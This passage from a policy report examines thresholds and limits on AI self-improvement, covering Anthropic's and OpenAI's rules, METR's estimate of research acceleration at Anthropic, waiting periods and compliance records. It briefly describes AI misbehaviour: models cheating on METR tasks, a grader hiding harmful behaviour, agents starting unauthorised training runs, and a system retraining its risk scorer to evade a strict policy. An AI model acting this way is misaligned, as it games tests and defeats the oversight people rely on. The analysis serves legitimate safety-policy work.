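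The paper then applies the rule to Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. The previous leading model, Opus 4.6, was 61 days old, so the paper compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5 instead and gets 2.66 times the baseline, well below five. The first two rows below are the paper's comparisons, and the third applies the same formula to a period of just over a year.

| Compared with | Points gained | Days | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
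|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 407 | 20.6 | 1.3 |

Every row is below five, so the fivefold threshold isn't met whichever row is used. Whether a twofold threshold is met depends on whether the assessor looks back four months or 13. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was within about a point of the old trend line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The paper's rule ignores Opus 4.7 because it was weaker than Mythos Preview, but someone who wanted to show that nothing had changed could cite it.

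The choice of baseline years also affects whether a company crosses a twofold threshold. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The industry's present rate of 15 points a year is already close to double the earlier rate of roughly 8. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. With an early baseline, a company could therefore appear to have crossed the threshold because of a new type of model, even if AI had done little of the research.

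Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used the period from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. The current baseline is the rate of progress expected without AI help. Under this baseline, a speed-up that came from people inventing reasoning models would not count toward the threshold, but someone has to estimate the expected rate.

A company has to keep its baseline years fixed, whichever years it chooses. If progress sped up by 50% every year and assessors always compared it with the previous year, the ratio would never exceed 1.5, even though progress after five years would be 7.6 times as fast as at the start.

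Anterola and colleagues acknowledge two further weaknesses. The rule is retrospective, because a model's score reflects work that people did before the model was available to help. They regard this as acceptable in a minimum rule. The index also cannot show why progress sped up, which might be only because a company bought more chips. They respond that faster progress makes other AI risks worse whatever its cause, and suggest that a threshold based only on the rate may be appropriate when the cause is uncertain. This is reasonable for someone who wants time to prepare for new capabilities, but less suitable for someone worried about a self-sustaining loop, because acceleration from a one-off purchase of chips would probably fade.

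A company could also stay below the threshold by delaying a release, since the rule uses release dates. According to the paper, the date when a model became available inside the company would be better, but outside audits may be needed to establish it.

### The May 2026 criticism of OpenAI's Critical level

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that OpenAI's threshold would trigger too late, that OpenAI certifies itself, and that nobody can measure the indicators. It also criticizes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor's release.

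To show how late the trigger is, the critique assumes that "several months" means six and that the pace of progress jumps to five times normal and stays there. It concludes that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before OpenAI had to stop. Those assumptions give two and a half years' worth (5 × 6 months), of which half a year's worth would have happened anyway. The total would reach three years if the six months came after a gradual two-month rise from the normal pace. Without that rise, and with "several months" meaning three, the total is 15 months' worth.

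In OpenAI's example, a generation takes four weeks. At that pace, a developer completes three generations in three months and six in six months, so it would have several new generations of models before it was sure that the first fast one had not been a fluke.

The critique contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two without accounting for how long each pace has to last. As the equivalence calculation showed, three months at five times the normal pace add as much extra progress as a year at twice the normal pace. The two thresholds differ more in reaction time, because a company moving at five times the normal pace has a quarter as long to respond to the same extra progress.

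The second objection rests on the system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Outside organisations examined the model's biological and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research tested it for sandbagging. According to the critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator. This seems to be the most serious of the three objections, because an imprecise threshold leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it, and here only the company that would have to halt applied it.

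The third objection, which is accurate about the wording, is that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, say how to recognise an equivalent one, specify how many months "several" means, or give a test for a superhuman research scientist. The critique also suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already fall within measurement error. It cites Epoch's estimate of how quickly pre-training becomes more efficient, which has a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. But those limits differ by a factor of only about 3.2, and some of the error would cancel if assessors used the same method before and after an acceleration. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for a twofold threshold, such as the one the critique uses as a contrast.

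The critique is right that pre-training accounts for only part of AI progress. Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning and tool use, whose contribution is harder to measure. OpenAI's November proposal would allow comparing perplexity across model generations. This would fill one gap in the 2025 wording, but it would also cover only pre-training.

OpenAI did begin revising the framework in 2026, though in response to other events. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite came as models approached more serious capabilities. OpenAI had just found that Astra might be Critical in cyber, and another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI still linked its assessment of Astra's cyber capabilities to the 2025 framework.

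### Halting at a time horizon of two months

The critique instead proposes halting development when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has reached two months, roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR collects tasks, times people doing them, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has the form

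*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the horizon.

This threshold has advantages over a rate of progress. Assessors need to test only one model, and they don't need a baseline year or a theory about what caused the improvement. But two months of work is about 330 hours, roughly 20 times the 16 hours above which METR considers measurements unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are long enough to show where a leading model starts to fail, so the upper part of the fitted curve depends heavily on its assumed shape.

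METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how wide the uncertainty can be. METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The critique assumes that horizons double every 3.5 months. At that rate, the three readings give very different warnings:

| Estimated horizon in June 2026 | Doublings left before 330 hours | Time left |
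|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | 4.9 | 17 months |
| 71 hours | 2.2 | 8 months |
| More than 270 hours | Less than 0.3 | At most a month |

Depending on how cheating was scored, OpenAI either would have had to prepare for an immediate halt or could have continued until late 2027. A developer and a regulator could each defend the result they preferred, so anyone using the threshold would have to decide beforehand how to score cheating.

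The critique's own estimate left roughly two years to prepare. METR counts working time, so two months is 330 hours. That is only 4.4 doublings, or 15 months, from a horizon of 16 hours, which was about the limit of METR's range in May. The two-year figure would be close to correct if two months were counted around the clock, as 1,460 hours.

Better tasks could fix part of this. Timing one skilled person on each of 30 tasks lasting 330 hours would cost about $1 million at $100 an hour, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. Testers would also have to check the results of months-long research, which is harder than checking whether a program runs. Some tasks would probably have no agreed correct answer.

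A two-month horizon, like any test-score threshold, also doesn't measure how much a model speeds up research. A model with a shorter horizon might already speed it up a lot because thousands of copies help staff with small tasks, and recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that this matters now.

### Measuring AI's contribution inside Anthropic

One way to measure AI's contribution is to ask its users. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied, perhaps because they remembered earlier METR findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. An early look at respondents' public output also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

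Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of this kind in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), in a review published in May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It judged the survey's sample too small and its questions too coarse and poorly framed. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work itself.

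Anthropic's 26% figure for research led by Claude comes from an automation index it published later. The figure had been below 1% in February, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share could rise a lot without research speeding up much if AI took over tasks that had never slowed research down.

Outsiders needed Anthropic's internal data to measure the pace directly. On 5 November 2026 the company allowed publication of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use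 of its models.

The central estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
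| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that anyone who saw only the released models could explain the scores as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. They also show that a threshold based on release dates could badly mislead outsiders.

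The estimate of 1.4 is the strongest reason for caution. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where improvement may be faster than elsewhere, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

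METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but calls this very uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though there are signs that this will change soon.

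Anthropic employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but they could be compatible with its own estimate. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 52% of their work and had no effect on the rest, they would be about 1.9 times as fast overall (1/(0.48 + 0.52/12) ≈ 1.9).

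Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even researchers at the two organisations were unsure how to interpret that evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the project, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

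### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's progress is below the fivefold threshold on every estimate in the table, including the upper limits. Anthropic's own twofold threshold is in the middle of METR's range.

Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same risk report, which METR could read. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

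METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

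According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

Whether she is right depends partly on the baseline. Suppose the present pace is 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI then contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be 1.18. Anthropic's threshold is based on the ratio of the actual pace to the pace without AI, which in this example is only about 1.6. With the same 80% share, the actual pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier one to be double the pace without AI.

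This calculation probably understates the ratio, because AI was already giving some help in the earlier period. If AI supplied a tenth of the earlier pace, the ratio rises to about 1.8. The threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects. If AI's contribution keeps growing and no obstacle appears, the company might well expect the ratio to reach two, even if it has not done so yet. Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend if this expected doubling counts than on the measured pace alone.

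Anthropic has not disputed the general picture. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its policy. The Straits Times reported that the company also announced its waiting period for new models before the end of the month.

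## Limits on using one model to build the next

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic, before its stock market listing in November 2026, disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. That definition concerns the speed of research. A developer or lawmaker could instead restrict what one model may contribute to the next. Such a rule would not require anyone to measure general ability or work out how much of an acceleration AI had caused, but it would need to specify which contributions it covers.

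### Four ways a model can help build its successor

In the simplest loop, a developer trains a model on its own filtered outputs. The model writes many mathematics problems with solutions, a program checks them, and the next round of training uses the ones that pass. This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains.

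When a model's solutions are used to train the next model, the checker that filters them matters most if the first model is weak. Suppose the checker accepts every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. If the model solves 70% of the problems, about 2% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If it solves only 20%, about 17% are wrong. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, but no comparable check exists for business plans or research ideas.

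A model can also grade its successor's training. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, one model judges another's answers against written principles, and training favours the answers it prefers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a grader with goals of its own could fail to report harmful behaviour. Even a grader without such goals can pass on its biases. If it prefers long answers, its successor will probably learn to write them, and may then grade the next model.

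In the third loop, a model improves training code. Anthropic asked Claude to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude made it about 52 times as fast, while an experienced researcher made it about four times as fast in several hours, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*. The task was narrow and had a clear score, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic could train its largest models 52 times as fast.

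Finally, AI agents can run research by choosing experiments, carrying them out and proposing changes based on the results. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company said that Claude does worse when the request is abstract than when a person has already set the goal, and it regards this weakness as the main barrier to a system that could build its successor alone.

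A rule against recursive fine-tuning would cover data, grades and training code, but not an agent that discovers a better neural network design and gives it to an engineer.

### Whether the gains continue

Self-improvement loops can produce large gains on small problems. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, an open software framework for AI agents. In one run, its self-improvement loop raised a small model's accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. The loop rejected one proposed change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. It adopted no changes on types of task that a capable model could already solve.

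The gains therefore stopped when no further improvement was possible. The run is weak evidence about what happens over many rounds, because Soni attributes the rise to a single strategy that the system proposed and adopted.

Test scores can also level off even when the loop hasn't weakened. Suppose a model starts at 20% and each round fixes 40% of its remaining failures. Its accuracy rises to 52%, then 71%, 83% and 90%. The gains shrink from 32 points to seven, although every round fixes the same share of failures. To find out whether a loop is weakening, testers have to keep adding harder problems.

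For AI development as a whole, the futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simple model shows what that would mean. Suppose each unit of progress leads, through better AI researchers, to *r* further units. The total is then

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1.

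A loop that is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself has an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback adds between 11% and 25% to progress from other sources. At *r* = 1, total progress has no limit. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The value of *r* may also rise as AI takes over more of the research, so a low estimate today doesn't justify waiting to design a limit until the loop sustains itself.

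### What a developer could limit, and how it could prove compliance

A rule could limit the number of training rounds between human approvals, the share of data or grades that comes from the previous model, or the previous model's permissions. It could also set a waiting period before a new model may do research.

| Example of a limit | Record that would show compliance | How a developer could comply and still defeat the purpose |
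|---|---|---|
| One training round for each human approval | A signed approval for every training job, matched against the computing cluster's own list of jobs | The approver signs without understanding the change |
| At most half of the training data or grades from the predecessor | A label of origin on each example and grade, totals for each run, and an auditor's check of a random sample | People lightly edit the model's drafts and label them as human work |
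| No permission for the model to start training jobs or change the grading code | The history of the model's permissions, with a log of every attempt to go beyond them | An engineer submits the model's code under their own name |
| No research use for a fixed number of days | A dated fingerprint of the finished model, and usage logs showing which version did each task | A nearly finished version does the work instead |

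(A fingerprint here is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.)

A limit on the share of training text that comes from the predecessor has to specify how to count that share. Suppose half of a collection of text comes from people and half from the predecessor, but the developer trains on the predecessor's half three times and on the human half once. The predecessor then supplies 75% of the text that the new model processes. A 50% cap would allow this unless it counted repeated use.

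These records also have to be hard to falsify. In Soni's system, each log entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so an old entry that has been altered no longer matches its fingerprint. This can reveal tampering, but it can't show that someone failed to record an event, so the table matches approvals against the cluster's own list of jobs.

Clymer and colleagues recommend tools that would detect AI agents seriously misusing a company's computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. An auditor could compare the computation used with the amount people authorised, but small discrepancies matter in a large company. If 1% of the computation on 100,000 chips is unexplained, that equals 1,000 chips running around the clock.

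### What would count as human approval

In 2024, a group of scientists that included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at Chinese and Western institutions, point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Their own proposals came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

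They call their four recommendations a bare minimum. By the time AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering, its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect misuse of computing power. By the time agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities, the company should quickly tell its home government about new catastrophic risks, and be able to stop people and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

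Under the paper's definitions, agents have automated most research when a company would lose more productivity by working without them than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The threshold for dramatic acceleration is stricter. Agents must be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and using less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training.

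A company could estimate whether it had reached the threshold for automation by taking agents away from some teams for a few weeks and comparing those teams' output with that of the others. The threshold for acceleration is much harder to check safely, since a full trial would mean letting agents build something catastrophic. Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as communication tools that don't trigger any action, so for now the proposals are closer to a list of preparations than to gates. They expect many of these preparations to take more than two years.

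The requirement that staff understand the work is the most useful of the four for defining approval. Clymer and colleagues also say developers should not let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. An engineer who signs whatever an AI summary recommends would not satisfy this.

Auditors could test approvals by calculating how much time engineers have to review each change. An engineer who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. Auditors could also plant harmful changes among the real ones and count how many the engineers reject. If a model makes five harmful changes, an engineer who catches 60% of such changes would miss at least one about 92% of the time, assuming the chance of catching each is independent of the others.

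### Separating routine development from recursion

A rule that required this much scrutiny of every use of AI in programming would stop ordinary work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, sees part of the problem as deciding which configurations need stronger safeguards.

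It makes sense to look at configurations because the same model can be harmless in one and worrying in another. Suppose that at one company a model suggests a correction to training code, and an engineer reads it, tests it and decides whether to use it. At another, the same model proposes the correction, runs the experiment, judges the result and starts the next training run overnight. A test of the model's ability would give the same score at both companies, but its permissions and the job records would show the difference.

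Intermediate cases are harder to classify. A person may choose the research goal while agents do everything else, or agents may choose the experiments while a person approves the budget. A regulator could require stronger safeguards whenever a model can both propose a change and put it into effect. Two assessors could check this from the model's permissions, but the rule would still miss cases where an engineer always accepts the model's proposals.

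Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but gives his own views in Hyperdimensional, compares weak recursion to Iron Age smiths using iron tools to make more iron. He sees almost no public evidence of strong, self-sustaining recursion. In METR's study of Anthropic, the models improved at well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people often did the specifying. He supports laws that would keep people in practical control of AI development, but opposes banning the use of AI as an input to it.

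Ball's distinction is more useful for deciding what to ban than for deciding what to monitor. He accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year than anyone has seen, including in fields such as biomedicine and cryptography where large-scale harm is possible. A company could have people in charge throughout and still produce dangerous models faster than outsiders could prepare for them.

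### A policy that can tighten but not loosen

Antahkarana has a rule for changes to its own restrictions. The system may make its policy stricter without asking anyone, but only a person can approve a looser one. Soni calls this "monotone tightening", and it works as follows:

1. The system proposes a change to a policy rule, such as a threshold or a list of blocked actions. The format has no way to express changes to the tests or to the code that judges proposals.
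2. A fixed procedure determines whether the change would tighten or loosen the policy, whatever the system claims.
3. The procedure tries the change on past cases and rejects it if its effects differ from the predicted ones.
4. A tightening that passes can take effect automatically. A loosening waits for a person.

In Soni's demonstration, the system gave each action a risk score and notified people when the score reached 0.80. After some near misses, it proposed lowering the threshold to 0.59. The lower threshold was stricter because more actions would trigger a notification, so the change took effect automatically.

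Soni tested this at a small scale. He built simplified models of the control logic and had a program check every state they could reach. The program covered 291 states for the central rule that the system cannot act without a valid permission, and 72 input combinations for the later gate that decides whether to adopt improvements in ability. He also built faulty versions to confirm that the checker would find the faults. One let an action bypass the permission system, and the checker found this in four steps. The framework's test suite grew from 122 tests to 563 over six further releases, and the original safety rules still held.

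He also tried to manipulate a real model with 7 billion parameters into taking forbidden actions, and the system blocked all 432 attacks. By the same calculation as for failed hacking attempts, the success rate of similar, independent attacks could still be as high as 0.7%. Attackers who studied the system might do better.

Soni acknowledges that the exhaustive checks cover the control logic but not the parts that learn. He also graded his own work and had not completed the outside challenge he proposes. The preprint shows that a one-way rule can be built and checked in a small system, but frontier developers have far more code and many ways to change it.

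The unchecked parts create a way around the rule. Suppose the notification threshold stays at 0.59, but the system retrains the component that assigns risk scores. An action that used to score 0.65 now scores 0.50, so it no longer triggers a notification. The system has become more permissive even though the written policy is as strict as before. A one-way rule would have to cover the scoring component as well as the threshold.

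The rule doesn't limit ability either, and Antahkarana's separate improvement loop increased ability considerably. But the same principle could apply to rules about ability. For example, a company might be free to lengthen a waiting period but need outside approval to shorten it.

### Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a waiting period for each Anthropic model that "advances the frontier". According to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), the company will not use such a model for research on upcoming models for 14 days after training it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that safety work is exempt. Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

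Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Developers could not shorten it. This speed limit is one of his five principles for legislation. He describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

The waiting period has a clear length, but it doesn't require a model to pass any test. If researchers found a worrying behaviour on day 13, this rule alone would still let the model begin research on day 15. Another safety rule might stop it, and the agency could stop it under Amodei's proposed law.

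How much people learn during a wait depends on how they use it. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic took 77 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, so even 14 days would give testers more time, provided they had access from the first day.

The phrase "advances the frontier" could mean that a model beats Anthropic's best or that it beats every company's best. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than an earlier model, so it might not trigger the wait if capability is measured overall, even if it were better at designing experiments. A better trigger might be any improvement on a fixed set of AI research tasks over the best model staff already use. Assessors would then have to run those tasks before anyone used the new model.

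The starting date can also be hard to identify because fine-tuning may continue for months after pre-training. If the waiting period starts only when training ends, a developer could still do research with a checkpoint from the previous week, which might be nearly as good as the finished model. A stricter rule would start a new waiting period for every version that crossed the trigger, and bar the use of earlier checkpoints in research too.

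The exemption for safety work is useful because it lets people use the new model to find its own faults or improve security. Ball notes that every frontier company's safety strategy relies on increasingly capable AI, and that research on alignment and on the inner workings of models can also improve capabilities. A team could therefore discover a better training method while using the new model for a genuine safety project.

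A company could keep the exemption narrow by recording the purpose of each use beforehand and keeping the results out of work on the next model until the wait ended. Urgent security fixes would need an exception. An auditor could then trace a result from the safety project to the training code and see whether anyone had used it early.

### How many generations a year

Let *T* be the number of days it takes to develop a new model with the help of the previous one, and let *W* be the waiting period. If each generation has to wait before helping with the next, there can be at most

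365/(*T* + *W*)

generations in a year. The table gives the number of complete generations.

| Development time | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 90 days | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 180 days | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wait matters most when development is fast. A 14-day wait adds only about 8% to the time for a generation that takes 180 days to develop, but it triples the time for one that takes seven days. Even if development took no time, a 14-day wait would limit it to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six and a 90-day wait to four. The best argument for adopting such a rule early is that it would add little delay now but would slow the loop if it later became very fast.

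The limit applies to successive generations, not to the total number of models, so a company can train several models in parallel and let their waiting periods overlap. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, but that doesn't mean each one helped build the next.

The formula also doesn't account for the size of each step. Eight generations that each improve some measure by 10% multiply it by about 2.1 (1.1⁸), while four that each improve it by 30% multiply it by about 2.9 (1.3⁴). A developer limited to four generations a year has a reason to make each step larger, which would give people less experience with intermediate models.

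Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Control rods absorb neutrons, so fewer are left to continue the reaction. A waiting period instead lengthens the time between generations and leaves the strength of the feedback, *r*, unchanged. If *r* is above 1, improvements keep growing from one generation to the next. Waiting only slows this growth, which may give people enough time to notice and intervene.

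### Work by the previous model

Research doesn't stop during the wait, since the previous model can continue it. Suppose that the new model would make research *v* times as fast as the old one does. In *W* days, the old model completes as much as the new one would have completed in *W*/*v* days. The time lost is therefore

*W*(1 − 1/*v*).

A 60-day wait delays research by 12 days if the new model would make research 1.25 times as fast, and by 30 days if it would make research twice as fast.

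*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of waiting periods using AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might progress to superintelligence. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new frontier model delays superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The totals are small because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

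Amodei argued in his September essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide that much time. Their exact figures depend on the assumptions of a single forecasting model, but the delay is short for a more general reason. Waiting delays progress only a little when successive AI models are similar, and more when a new one is a large advance.

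Besides causing a delay, the rule gives safety work a temporary advantage, because safety researchers can use the new model during the wait while capabilities researchers have to use the old one. A forecast of arrival dates doesn't measure this advantage. It could be worthwhile if the company assigned enough people and computing power to safety, but the rule doesn't require that.

### Critics who want stronger limits

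Two months before Anthropic adopted its rule, Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, called for a stricter approach in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). He repeated a request by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, that governments press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. Brakel also wanted countries to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with an international agreement, and said that private companies could not be trusted to police themselves.

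Brakel's limit would lift when there was evidence of safety, whereas Anthropic's lifts after a set time. His condition is closer to the purpose of a limit, but someone would have to decide whether the research had succeeded. A government could combine the two by setting a minimum wait and extending it until an assessor was satisfied. Amodei's agency could be the assessor if the law specified what it should look for.

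The blog thezvi supports the direction of Amodei's legislative proposals but doubts they are strong enough. It calls Anthropic's idea of responsible practice, which Amodei hopes other companies will copy, still "woefully inadequate". It also warns that companies could produce risk reports that satisfy the law without following its spirit. A waiting period would face the same problem if each company decided for itself which models advanced the frontier and which work counted as safety.

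His larger objection is that there may be very little time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi wrote in November that superintelligence in 2027 was a real possibility and that he had seen no plan likely to make it go well. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. For anyone who accepts that forecast, a 37-day delay is far too short.

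Naam, by contrast, estimates that the feedback loop is still five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. If that's right, Anthropic's wait gives people time to test their procedures before they need them. The disagreement is therefore largely about how strong the loop is, which outsiders can't measure well while companies withhold the relevant evidence.

### Critics who see harm or self-interest

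Some industry objections concern who would gain power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker reports these objections in an article hostile to Amodei.

Regulators pose the greatest risk where they have the most discretion, so the power to extend a 60-day wait indefinitely is riskier than a fixed wait. Lawmakers could require the agency to publish its reasons, renew each extension separately and allow appeals. Whether the wait would favor incumbents depends partly on which models trigger it. If it applied only to frontier models, most start-ups would never face it, but one that did would have to prove compliance with far fewer staff than an incumbent.

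Accusations of self-interest predate the waiting period. In June, after Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the company wanted the government to save people from Anthropic itself. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought Anthropic didn't want a pause and had timed its rhetoric for the stock market listing. Mint's *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI* reported both reactions.

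Anthropic has since accepted a short wait that its competitors have not. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* interprets the difference between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and competition. Amodei says that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead, which is a reason to want a law that applies to everyone. Such a law would also stop competitors from overtaking Anthropic while it waits, so Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to support it.

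A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If a 60-day wait delayed American companies by 126 days in total and Chinese companies kept their pace, a six-month lead would shrink by about two-thirds. It would shrink less if Chinese progress partly depends on following American models, because the delay would then slow Chinese companies too.

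Ball's objection to banning AI as an input also applies, less strongly, to the waiting period. For 14 or 90 days, a company could not use its best model to improve the next one, however closely people supervised the work. This would also delay any benefits that depend on better models, including new medicines. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on what testers find during it. If they looked hard enough during several waiting periods and found nothing that changed how a company used its models, the case for 90 days would be weaker.

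## Caps on training computation and inference depth

A waiting period starts only when a company has finished a model. A limit on computation can apply earlier, because developers have to plan the size of a training run before they begin it. For a standard language model, the total is roughly

*C* = 6*ND*,

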